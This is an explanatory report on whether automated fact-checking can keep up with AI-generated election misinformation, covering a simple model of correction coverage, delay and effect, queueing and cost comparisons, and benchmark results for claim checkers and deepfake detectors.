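# Can AI fact-checking keep pace with AI-generated content in elections?

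## What fact-checking has to keep up with

Fact-checkers test public claims against evidence and publish the results. Fact-checking began within journalism and became a distinct practice over the last twenty years or so, according to *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025). Independent organisations such as Snopes in the United States and BOOM in India now check political statements, news reports and social media posts. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, gives these organisations more to check, but language models can also help them search for evidence, translate it and draft fact-checks. During an election, corrections published after the polls close are too late to inform anyone's vote.

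Whether fact-checking can keep pace has no single answer, because false content matters only if someone produces it, it reaches people, and it changes what they think or do. Cheaper generation helps a great deal with producing false content but much less with the other two steps.

AI can increase how much a propaganda operation publishes. At its height in 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week about the US election, which took a team of 400 people, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a smaller operation that switched to AI. DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news page, copied articles from other outlets until 20 September 2023, then began rewriting them with an OpenAI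 language model. Its daily output rose to about 2.4 times the level of its busier months before the switch. The researchers also had 880 American adults read the site's articles on the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch. Both sets moved readers towards the articles' arguments, with no significant difference between them. Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that something else inside the operation changed at the same time as the switch.

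Producing more articles does not automatically bring more readers. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on AI and the 2024 elections, treats attention as the main bottleneck because a false item has no effect until somebody sees it, and voters in a campaign already face more messages than they can take in. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan similarly argue that AI cuts the cost of making misinformation but not the cost of distributing it.

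That seems mostly right, with two exceptions that matter for elections. First, *Don't Panic Yet* acknowledges that AI content could have more influence where few other messages circulate, and a rumour about one polling station on the eve of a vote fits that description fairly well. Second, producing many versions of a post can slightly increase its distribution, and a language model can write them at almost no cost. In Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee turned whistleblower, says propagandists "just keep tweaking the post a little bit" until some versions get past moderation.

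Voters are hard to persuade with paid advertising. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a field experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable American voters each received an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect. But this result concerns political advertising, and a false notice about where or when to vote can do damage without changing anyone's loyalties.

### The steps of a correction

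Researchers usually divide fact-checking into choosing a claim, searching for evidence, assigning a verdict and writing it up. Warren and colleagues follow this scheme and leave out distribution, since social media managers rather than fact-checkers tend to handle it. An assessment of pace has to include distribution, because a verdict can't correct a rumour for people who never see it. The full process is therefore to notice the content, decide whether it is worth checking, find evidence, reach a verdict, publish it, and get it to the people who saw the content.

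A hypothetical example shows where AI can speed up the spread of a rumour. On the Friday before a Sunday election, someone writes in a neighbourhood chat group that the county will throw out postal ballots signed in blue ink. By evening, other people have copied the message to public platforms, and one of them has used a language model to post forty rewordings.

Software can quickly detect the public versions and group them as one claim. Wolfe and Mitra (2024) interviewed 38 people at 29 fact-checking organisations for *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking*. One of them already had ChatGPT summarise the top 200 headlines from unreliable websites and email the summary every six hours. No such feed covers the private chat group, so a member has to forward the message to a tipline, a messaging account that receives suspicious content for checking.

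The next step is deciding whether to check a claim. Automated systems filter claims early because retrieving evidence and verifying claims takes substantial resources at scale, as Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga explain in *ContextClaim* (2026). Their filter uses Wikipedia to look up the people, places and organisations in a claim before classifying it as checkable or not. The blue-ink message would easily pass this filter. An editor must still decide whether it deserves a small team's Friday evening ahead of a dozen other rumours, and may also worry that a denial will spread the rumour to people who had never heard it.

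The time AI saves varies most when gathering evidence. One of Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees used a model to write search queries, often in languages the fact-checker did not speak, which would otherwise take hours. If the county has a web page on ballot signatures, a model can find it in seconds. Claim matching, or recognising that a new post repeats a claim already checked, might turn up a verdict from an earlier election, though perhaps for a county with different rules. If nothing online mentions ink, somebody has to phone the election office and may get no answer on a Friday evening.

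Researchers have settled on a standard task for reaching a verdict, in which a system receives a claim, retrieves the most relevant documents, and predicts whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tests retrieval and prediction separately and together. This matters because a system that reasons well will still reach the wrong answer if it retrieves the wrong county's rules. Everyone Wolfe and Mitra interviewed insisted on human review of AI output before publication, and two considered 90% accuracy too low. Models have improved greatly since those interviews, in the winter of 2023–24, but an organisation that publishes a wrong verdict about ballots two days before a vote is still responsible for it, whichever model it used.

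Publishing a fact-check now takes much less work. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) presents a system for drafting complete fact-checking articles, whereas earlier research stopped at a verdict or a short justification. An editor can review such a draft much faster than write one.

The correction then has to reach the people who saw the rumour. AI can translate the article or turn it into narration for a short video, but the platform controls whether a correction appears beside the forty posts, and only a member of the chat group can paste the tipline's answer there. The slowest step for this rumour is reaching the election office by phone. If the office doesn't answer until noon on Saturday, saving an hour on drafting makes little difference.

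### Truth, AI origin and source

Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video made or altered with generative AI, whether or not the maker meant to deceive. A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or audio clip that depicts a real person saying or doing something they did not. A cheapfake misleads without generative AI, through editing, a false label or old footage placed in a new context. Misinformation is any false or misleading information, and writers often reserve "disinformation" for falsehoods spread on purpose.

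When people ask whether a video is "fake", they may want to know whether its claim is true, whether AI made the file, or where the file came from. These questions are often hard to separate when the file is a fake recording of a politician, such as the one that circulated before Slovakia's 2023 election, but in many other cases they have different answers.

Election misinformation can spread without AI-generated content. Someone could post a genuine video of workers carrying ballot boxes out of a school, which a television crew filmed during a routine delivery four years earlier, with a false caption about stolen votes. A perfect AI detector would correctly pass the video as authentic. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a real case that took only slightly more work, in which an editor cut the word "not" from a speech where the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi said that Narendra Modi would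 not win.

AI-generated content can also be used without deceiving anyone. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI clone of it to read out messages he had typed, while he was in the room. Such open use is common in some countries. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of India and Taiwan, found that Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks, and aimed to persuade rather than deceive.

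A clip can be open about its source and still mislead. Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims*, examined a series of AI-generated ads by Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit. One ad, which drew millions of views, showed the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico in a dress, singing about transgender children. Viewers could learn who published it, and many could surely guess that AI had made it, but the ads distorted Talarico's words and positions.

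People also falsely claim that real files are AI-generated. During the 2024 US campaign, a viral claim held that photographs of crowds greeting Kamala Harris were fabricated, because the side of her plane showed no reflection of them. Thousands of people had been there, but the plane was angled away from them, as the Atlantic Council (2024) explained. A politician can exploit the same kind of doubt to dismiss a genuine recording as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend.

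Skill at one of these questions does not carry over to the others. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports tests that the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. All six chatbots declined to endorse false claims about rigged machines and mass voter fraud, even under pressure, though they made small factual errors. But most of them failed to recognise AI-generated images, audio and video, including images they had produced themselves.

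### Responses and how to measure them

The main responses differ in which of these questions they address. Claim checkers assess whether a statement is true by retrieving evidence and returning a verdict. They need the claim in words, so for a video, a person or another model must first identify the claim being made.

Detectors check a file for traces of generation, such as lighting that does not fit the scene or lips out of sync with the sound, to estimate whether AI made it. They miss some synthetic files and flag some genuine ones, and even a correct result does not show whether the claim is true.

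In Community Notes, the crowd note system on the platform X, volunteers can write short notes on posts to dispute a claim, point out the use of AI or identify old footage. A note becomes public once volunteer raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Provenance data record how a file was made and edited, and are attached to the file or embedded in it. Content Credentials add a cryptographic signature to this record. The record helps only if a person or program reads it, and *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots were not checking for the digital labels that California now requires in AI-generated images.

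Accuracy and coverage are two of the four measures for comparing these responses. Accuracy is how often a system's verdicts are right, and it matters whether the errors fall on true claims or false ones. Coverage is the share of misleading posts, or of views of them, that receive a visible correction. These shares can be very different. If ten posts carry the blue-ink rumour and one of them gets 9,000 of the 10,000 views, a note on that post alone gives 10% coverage by posts and, if it appears early enough, close to 90% by views.

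Delay is the time between a post's appearance and a correction that its viewers can see. An article on a fact-checker's own website doesn't end the delay for someone who sees only the post. Effect on readers is the change a correction makes in what people believe, share or do. Exposure, the number of times people see a piece of content, underlies all of these. DC Weekly's output is a count of pieces produced, which is a very poor measure of exposure.

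### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use a mathematical model to work out how coverage, delay and effect combine, and which of them is worth improving first. The numbers put into the model have to come from elsewhere, and if they are bad, the results will be precise but wrong.

Benchmark tests measure accuracy on claims whose answers researchers already know, which makes systems easy to compare but overstates how well they handle new claims. One interviewee told Wolfe and Mitra that academic evaluation is "always retrospective" because, by the time researchers run the test, a web search brings up plenty of material refuting the claim. That material probably wasn't available on the day the rumour appeared. Much of the older research didn't include a search for evidence at all. Warren and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 31% of papers on automating fact-checking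 included any method for retrieving evidence.

Experiments on readers give the best evidence of cause and effect because participants are randomly assigned to see a correction or not. But the participants have usually agreed, often for money, to look at whatever the researchers show them. An experiment can therefore show how a label affects people who read it without showing how many people scrolling through a feed would notice it.

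Records from working systems capture real users and real delays, but their cases are not a random sample. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 82,076 misleading posts on X and classed 7.33% of them as AI-generated. After adjusting for the type of content and account, they found that the AI posts drew about 12% more impressions than the others. Every post in the data had already received a public note, so the 7.33% may not hold for misleading posts in general, and the data cannot show how many posts never received a note.

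Reports from a single election can establish who published what, when the correction came and how platforms reacted. They can rarely isolate one fake's effect on the result, because too much else happens in the last week of a campaign.

Counts across many elections give a broad picture, but they miss AI content that nobody recognised. By October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated ads in the US midterm campaign, worth more than $137 million. The project said this figure was "almost certainly" too low because AI use is so hard to detect, Xinhua reported. Counts can also include content wrongly identified as AI. When Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections, they found that one of the videos featured a hired stage actor.

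## A simple model of coverage, delay and effect

The share of harmful spread that corrections avert is roughly c × r × e, where spread means all the views or shares that a set of misleading posts would collect if nobody corrected them. Coverage, c, is the fraction of that spread that belongs to posts that get corrected. The second factor, r, is the fraction of those posts' spread that is still to come when the corrections appear, and it shrinks as the delay grows. The effect on readers, e, is the fraction of that remaining spread that the corrections prevent.

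The table shows an illustrative example. Its starting values come from studies of Community Notes on X, but the studies used different samples, so the results show how the factors interact and do not estimate what notes achieve.

| Case | c | r | e | Share of spread averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.8% |
| Twice the coverage | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 1.7% |
| Earlier corrections | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 2.5% |
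| Both | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 5.0% |

Earlier corrections avert more of the spread here only because r triples, from 0.2 to 0.6, while coverage doubles. Tripling coverage would have the same effect. Coverage has the most room to improve, since it could in principle rise elevenfold from 9%, while r could rise fivefold and e only about twofold. But correcting every misleading post would avert only 9% of the spread if corrections always arrived as late as in the first row, and correcting 9% of posts instantly would avert about 4%. In an election, r should also exclude any spread after the polls close.

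### Where the inputs come from

The first two values come from Laprevotte (2026), *Needs More Ratings*, which reports that X publishes 9% of proposed notes and cites earlier findings that notes appear after roughly 80% of a post's engagement has occurred. The 9% is a share of proposed notes, and many misleading posts never get one. The value of e comes from Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, who found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Views fell by only 13.5%, and using that figure lowers the first row from 0.8% to 0.2%. Estimates of e also conflict. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one team that first found a 61% cut in spread and later found no effect on engagement.

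Slaughter and colleagues measured the fall in reposts both after the note and over the post's whole life, which allows a partial check on the model. Dividing the second by the first gives r, which is 0.25 on average, 0.5 for notes that arrived within 12 hours, and about 0.02 for those that took more than 47 hours. So r = 0.6 would require notes to arrive faster than the typical note in the fastest quarter of their 2023 sample. The slowest notes also reduced later reposts by much less, 6% against 50% for the fastest. If that pattern is causal, which their method can't establish, delay makes a correction miss more of the spread and also weakens its effect on the rest, a combination that multiplying averages hides.

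Coverage changes with the unit of counting. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify. Only 3.3% of these posts displayed a note, but they held 5.3% of the likes. Posts on which someone had at least written a note made up 15.6% of the total and held 33.6% of the likes. Volunteers evidently do find the popular posts, but most of their notes there stay hidden. Coverage weighted by views may be far higher than coverage counted by posts, as in the blue-ink example, but in this sample, with likes as a stand-in for views, the gap was a factor of 1.6. (The posts were not all misleading, either. Among those Grok judged false, 7% displayed a note.)

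It also matters whether people can see the correction. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, followed 135 rumours on Twitter (now X) during the 2022 US midterms. Professional fact-checkers had addressed 47% of the rumours, which accounted for 52% of the posts. On average, their articles came out after 79% of a rumour's posts had appeared. Putting 0.52, 0.21 and 0.46 into the formula gives 5%, six times the figure in the first row of the table. But the articles were on other websites, and fact-checks made up less than 1.2% of the conversation about the rumours, so the true c was a small fraction of 0.52. Grok's median answer took 59 seconds, which puts r close to 1, but its answers appear among the replies, which Wack and Warren note often have a small audience.

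### When more fakes make a difference

The formula does not include the number of fakes. More fakes can still lower coverage, if checkers fall behind, and raise the total spread, if the extra fakes reach an audience. Whether either happens depends on what the extra fakes are.

Many copies of one claim are the easiest case for fact-checkers. With claim matching, they can apply one verdict to all forty rewordings of the blue-ink rumour. Generating more rewordings adds very little checking work unless one changes the claim itself, for example by naming another county.

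Checking many distinct claims that few people see would take far more work and correct little exposure. Recent data suggest that most posts fall into this group. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, examined 18,884 tweets from the 2024 US election that linked to news sites with known credibility ratings. The top 10% of tweets received 98.1% of all impressions. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every tweet gets the same audience and approaches 1 when a single tweet gets all the impressions, was 0.972. Doubling the number of tweets in the bottom 90%, with similar audiences for the new ones, would have raised total impressions by only about 2%. The sample mixes reliable and unreliable sites, and the unreliable ones received about a fifth of the impressions, so it describes the inequality of attention in general better than the inequality among false claims.

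Retweets are also unevenly distributed in samples that contain only misinformation, though the one sample with comparable detail is less extreme. In *Too Little, Too Late* (2025), 500 misleading tweets about the war in Ukraine drew 877,579 retweets, with a mean of 1,755 and a median of 283. *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (2026) attributes a disproportionate part of the spread to a small number of accounts that create content. *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026) scored accounts on Truth Social, Donald Trump's platform, by their influence on election rumours in 2024. Trump's score was nearly double the next highest, though he posted only 29 of about 11,000 rumour posts. In the week after he posted a claim that 20% of ballots in Pennsylvania were fraudulent, posts in the same category of rumour rose by 35%.

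A checker could therefore cover much of the exposure by watching a few hundred accounts. This works less well when many distinct claims each spread widely from places nobody was watching. Some evidence suggests that AI-generated misinformation tends to spread this way. Drolsbach and colleagues found that it was more likely than other misinformation to come from smaller accounts, and also more likely to go viral. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) defined viral posts as the top 1% each month by reposts, likes and replies. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral misleading image posts as among misleading image posts overall, and the ratio for AI-generated videos was 1.25. Real footage with a false caption was slightly under-represented among viral posts.

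Voters' limited attention keeps most new fakes from spreading this widely. But going from five widely seen false claims a day to fifty would still overwhelm a small fact-checking team, and the data on concentration don't rule that out.

### Checking as a queue

Suppose that 120 new claims arrive each day and a team can check 40. The backlog grows by 80 a day. If the team works in order of arrival, a claim that comes in at the end of the tenth day has 800 others ahead of it and waits 20 days. The team eventually checks every claim, so coverage is nominally complete, but r falls towards zero.

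Hiring staff or buying software helps only until arrivals exceed capacity again. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper about institutions such as patent offices and courts, proves that a workload growing at a compound rate must eventually exceed a capacity that grows by a fixed amount each year. If work grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling capacity delays that point by 2.6 years. Capacity that also compounds can keep up if it grows at least as fast as the workload, and capacity for the parts of fact-checking that software can do might grow that fast. The comparison with patent offices is imperfect, however, because they have to examine every application, whereas a fact-checker can ignore a rumour.

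The result depends heavily on which claims the team ignores. If it picks 40 of the day's 120 claims at random, it covers about a third of the exposure. With r and e as in the first row of the table, that averts 3% of the spread. If audiences are as uneven as in the election tweets, the top 12 claims hold about 98% of the exposure. A team that ranks claims by expected exposure could then cover nearly all of it in less than a third of its day and avert 9% of the spread. Another thousand claims that nobody reads would add sorting work but barely change this result.

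Of course, nobody knows the final audience of a post when it appears. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, study this problem for platform moderation, where the cost of leaving a harmful post in the queue is the views it gathers meanwhile. In their example, a reviewer can handle one post per period, and two arrive:

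- A text post gathers 2 units of views in each of five periods, 10 in all.
- A video gathers 3 units in its first period. Half of all videos then stop, and the other half gather 6 units in each of the next four periods.

A new video has a higher expected total than a new text post, 15 units against 10, so the usual rules always send the reviewer to the video. Every text post then goes unreviewed, which adds 10 units per period. It is better to let the video wait one period and review it only if it takes off. Each video then adds 3 units, but the reviewer is free for a new text post half the time, and the average total falls to 8 units per period. In simulations with real view histories from YouTube and invented probabilities of a violation, a method based on this idea needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours for the same result. Waiting is less useful just before an election, when there may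 be only one period left.

The ranking shouldn't depend on exposure alone. Meta also weighs a post's predicted severity and the time a review takes when ordering its review queues, according to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024). Weighing severity seems essential for elections, because a false closing time for one polling station may stop more people from voting than a silly video with a million views. Fact-checkers in 2022 did not obviously rank by exposure or severity. Wack and colleagues found checks for 54% of the fastest-spreading rumours, barely above the overall rate. All nine rumours about statistically improbable results got a check, but only six of the 32 about obstacles to voting did.

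X's own AI note writer is a working example of a ranked queue. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software takes the newest posts first within each queue and gives priority to those with the most user requests and the best chance of a published note. It also screens out many posts with too few viewers. When there are more posts than it can handle, it skips the old and obscure ones, so r stays high for the rest.

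This model assumes that faster drafting means more finished checks, which may not hold when human judgement is the scarce resource. If a check takes a journalist four hours, one of them spent drafting, a perfect drafting tool raises output by only a third. Where notes depend on volunteer ratings, extra drafts can even reduce coverage. Suppose that volunteers give 10,000 ratings a day and a note needs ten before it can appear, so at most 1,000 notes a day can qualify. If AI writers submit 2,000 drafts and the ratings fall evenly on all of them, each gets five and none appears. Real systems don't spread ratings evenly, but ratings are limited enough that Miller and colleagues designed their AI writer to economise on them, and Laprevotte regards the selection of notes as the main bottleneck now that AI can write them.

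### What a fake costs and what a check costs

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. Poynter (2024) reported that the street magician who made the audio said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. Fortune (2024) reported that the political consultant behind the call confirmed paying $150 for the recording. Neither figure includes the cost of placing the calls.

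Text is even cheaper to produce. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write 5,880 false or misleading articles and used an AI agent with web search for the checking. Checking an article cost 3 to 169 times as much as writing it. The cheapest models wrote an article for about a tenth of a cent, while checking one cost over 20 cents, around two-thirds of it for web searches. Part of the gap is due to using one fairly expensive model as the checker.

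At list prices, too, checking an article costs more than generating it. Models charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. *PremiseCheck* (2026) gives OpenAI's prices as $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written for GPT-5.5, and $0.75 and $4.50 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Generating a 1,000-token article costs 3 cents on the larger model and less than half a cent on the smaller, before the cost of the prompt. A check that reads 40,000 tokens of web pages and writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and verdict costs 29 cents on the larger model, before any search fees. Most of that is the cost of reading the web pages.

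These ratios overstate the checker's disadvantage. A propagandist pays for every fake, including those that flop, while a checker who ranks content well pays mostly to check the fakes that spread. If each fake costs a tenth of a cent and one in a thousand finds an audience, the propagandist spends $1 for each success, compared with 20 cents to check it. A thousand such checks cost about $200, which even a modest newsroom could afford in the last week of a campaign.

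Human review is the larger expense, and the 20 cents does not cover it. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, some of the articles attributed invented claims to real institutions and government agencies, and the checking agent could not settle these claims without an expert or non-public data. A person has to settle such cases. An hour of that work costs far more than any of the token prices above, and cheaper models do not reduce that cost.

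### Private messages, deterrence and trust

The model counts only public posts and the corrections beside them. It should also count private spread, which usually has much lower coverage. The Biden robocall, for example, had no public post to attach a note to. If 40% of a rumour travels through calls and closed chats where no correction appears, the first row of the table falls from 0.8% to 0.5%. Tiplines would recover a little of this, for people who think to ask. The private share is generally unknown, so including it makes the result more uncertain as well as lower.

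Deterrence would increase the share of spread averted. The formula takes the supply of fakes as given, but some people may never post one if they expect a correction or a prosecution. If deterrence removes a share d of the spread before it starts, the total averted becomes d + (1 − d) × c × r × e. With d at 5%, the first row rises from 0.8% to 5.8%, so a weak deterrent could matter more than all the corrections together. It is hard to tell whether such a deterrent exists. The consultant behind the robocall faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and Poynter observed that the episode stood out partly because nobody repeated it, but a single case can't show that the penalties were the reason. Corrections can also lead people to delete their posts. Miller and colleagues cite a finding that notes raise the odds of deletion by 103%. Deleting a post stops all its later spread, so it should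 count as e = 1, and studies that follow only surviving posts would leave out this effect.

The model needs a separate term for loss of trust, because the harm there is that people disbelieve true things. When CNN reported in 2024 that Mark Robinson, then North Carolina's lieutenant governor, had written offensive comments on a pornography forum, Robinson blamed AI. An expert called that explanation nearly impossible. Fakes make such denials more plausible even if every fake is promptly corrected, so this damage depends on how many fakes people hear about and hardly at all on c × r × e. Corrections may add to the damage. Wack and Warren cite survey experiments in which fact-checking lowered belief in accurate claims as well as false ones. A net figure would subtract the lost belief in accurate claims.

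It would also credit checks that confirm true posts. On X, coverage by such checks is zero by design, because the rules don't allow notes saying that a post is not misleading to appear in public. Volunteers wrote 2,981 of these notes on posts in the sample. Grok rated 51% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict as true.

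## Benchmark tests of automated fact-checkers and deepfake detectors

In the model so far, every correction is accurate. Most evidence on the accuracy of automated systems comes from benchmark tests. Software now checks written claims fairly well at very low cost. Synthetic media detectors do much worse on files from real platforms. Both lose accuracy on new material, which is most of what fact-checkers see during an election.

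### The claim-checking pipeline

Suppose a post reads: "Disgusting. The county closed 12 of its 40 polling places last month, all of them in student areas, to stop young people voting." An automated checker first has to find the checkable parts. "Disgusting" is an opinion, but the closures are a matter of public record. The motive might be checkable if an official had written it down, but a web search will usually find nothing on it.

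The system then splits the sentence into three claims: the county closed 12 of 40 polling places last month, all 12 were in student areas, and it did so to stop young people voting. Splitting matters because much of a misleading text can be true. When Huang and colleagues had models rewrite genuine news articles into misleading ones, the checking agent still found support for 83% of the claims in articles rewritten by one method, compared with about 96% in the originals.

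The system then searches for evidence. A sparse search ranks documents by the words they share with the query, while a dense search compares numerical representations of meaning. A sparse search for closed polling places could easily miss the county's notice if it used the phrase "consolidating voting precincts", but a dense search would probably find it. Many systems combine the two. Checking the claim about student areas also requires two documents, a list of the closed sites and something that shows where students live. For claims like this, some systems use the first results to write follow-up queries.

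A language model reads the best passages and gives a verdict. If the county's records confirm the 12 closures but show that only five were near a campus, the evidence supports the number, refutes "all of them" and does not establish the motive. The choice of a single label is partly a matter of convention, since both "refuted" and "conflicting evidence" would be defensible.

Finally, the system writes a justification with its sources. The justification and the verdict don't always agree. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a test claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the right sentence and reasoned correctly that it refuted the claim, but entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage backed it.

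### FEVER, AVeriTeC and the best recent scores

FEVER, released in 2018, consists of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia, each labelled with one of the three standard verdicts. For claims that Wikipedia can settle, a system earns credit under the FEVER score only if it gives the right label and returns a complete set of the sentences that annotators marked as evidence. This is an easy form of fact-checking, because all the evidence is in Wikipedia and the claims often share its wording.

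AVeriTeC, from 2023, is closer to newsroom work. It contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, according to *ClaimCheck* (2025), with evidence from the web and a fourth label for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that a verdict counts towards the official score only if the system's evidence passes a threshold when compared with the annotators' evidence. The organisers made this comparison by matching words in the 2024 contest and by using a language model as the judge in 2025.

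The new method changed the ranking. Ullrich and Drchal (2025), in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, reprint the 2025 results under both methods. The organisers' baseline system scored highest under word matching, with 0.50, but tied for last under the new method, with 0.20. Ullrich and Drchal's system won with 0.33, meaning it gave the right verdict with adequate evidence for a third of the claims. Many of its other verdicts may also have been right, but without adequate evidence. It took 54 seconds per claim on a single graphics card, within the contest's one-minute limit.

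Verdict accuracy alone is easier to compare across years. Two leading systems from the 2024 contest, InFact and HerO, reached 72.4% and 75.2% on AVeriTeC's development claims. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) report a best result of 76.9% on nearly the same set, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They turned the fact-checking guidelines of the news agency AFP into written instructions that a model can open when it needs them. Their system reached 74.8% with the older GPT-4o, at 51 seconds and 7 cents per claim, and 74.2% with the smaller GPT-4o mini, at 53 seconds and 0.4 cents per claim. These costs cover only the language model.

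The gain of less than two points in two years probably reflects the test more than a lack of progress. These systems mostly ran on small or ageing models, and the answer key contains errors. For *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, two language models reviewed 40 apparent mistakes by fact-checking systems on four benchmarks. Both judged 38% of them to be errors in the key or debatable cases, and the paper treats gaps of less than about five points as noise.

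Professional fact-checkers also disagree with each other. Wack and Warren cite a study of 188 posts in which Grok-3, an earlier version of X's chatbot, agreed with a professional 57.9% of the time, and the professionals agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. A perfect score on live posts may therefore not be a meaningful goal.

### Search errors and judgement errors

Finding the evidence is the larger problem. Chen and colleagues cite accuracies of 54% to 73% for systems that search for their own evidence, and over 81% for systems that receive the annotators' evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* includes a small test of a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 63 AVeriTeC claims. The model scored 87% with the annotators' evidence, 81% with no evidence and 38% with passages from a simple word-matching search. It may have done worse with these passages than with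 no evidence because it followed its instructions and judged the claims by irrelevant text. A second round of searching raised the 38% only to 48%.

More elaborate searching doesn't reliably help, though. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a small open model on 293 claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC under two conditions. In the easy condition, the system searched a small store built from the annotators' evidence, and one search almost always found everything it needed. In the hard condition, it searched the full collections, which include some twenty million Wikipedia passages, and accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Planning questions in advance, searching repeatedly or letting the model choose its own tools did not restore the lost accuracy. In the easy condition, these methods used two to nine times as many model calls with no consistent gain.

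The system also made errors when it had complete evidence. In the easy condition, it answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, even though it had all the evidence it needed for 33 of them. The model abstained on 15 of those 33. On the other 18, it gave a definite verdict, but automatic rules overturned it. On AVeriTeC, these rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65%.

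Accuracy counts unnecessary abstentions and wrong verdicts as equal errors, but an election desk wouldn't. An unnecessary "not enough information" leaves a rumour unchecked until a person reviews it, while a false "supported" on a claim about polling hours could send voters to a polling station when it is closed. A newsroom might sensibly accept rules that lower accuracy by six points if they prevented enough wrong verdicts, and a single accuracy figure can't show whether they do.

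### Breaking news, images and other languages

When a rumour first spreads, there may be no published evidence about it. To test how this affects fact-checking, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LiveFact*, took 737 news events from November 2025 and had a model write 4,392 claims about them, which human annotators then checked. The tested models saw only evidence dated up to a cut-off, mostly page titles, outlets and dates. Qwen3-235B, which had the best overall score, classified 52% of claims correctly when the cut-off was three days before the event, 80% when it was the day of the event and 82% when it was three days after.

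The 52% partly reflects guessing, because there is often nothing to verify before an event. Xu and colleagues therefore scored the models a second time, counting "ambiguous" as correct wherever the evidence could not settle the claim, as was the case for 84% of claims at the earliest date. None of the 18 models beat a program that always answers "ambiguous". The closest scored 83%, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 24% because it kept giving definite verdicts without evidence. The quick recovery to 80% depends on press coverage of the event. International outlets report a summit the same day but may never report a rumour about one polling station.

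Claims with images add another search problem. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 80% of online claims combine text with other media. The contest it describes used 352 test claims with images and, like AVeriTeC, gave credit for a verdict only if the evidence was good enough. The best of six teams scored 0.55, against 0.11 for the baseline. For two-thirds of these claims, the original fact-checkers had used reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture. Some of the remaining difficulty is in extracting text from web pages. The winning team recovered 24% more text about the written part of the claims, largely by loading pages in a real browser instead of using a basic scraper that returned cookie notices and menus.

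Video is even harder to check, since a system has to transcribe the speech, choose frames to search for and work out which of several statements is the claim. Nearly all of these tests are also in English. Ullrich and Drchal tuned their winning system only for English, and *LiveFact* uses mainly English-language sources. A score of 75% on AVeriTeC is therefore weak evidence that a system can check a rumour in Slovak or Tamil, languages in which a search will find fewer pages. Newsrooms have had to work around that gap themselves.

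### Why scores on old claims are too high

Tests on claims that somebody has already checked give the system the benefit of hindsight, as one of Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees complained. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) gives the example of the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts making this claim in 2020 and allowed them again in May 2021, when the idea had begun to receive serious attention. A model that judges the claim today can use information about how the story developed that nobody had in April 2020.

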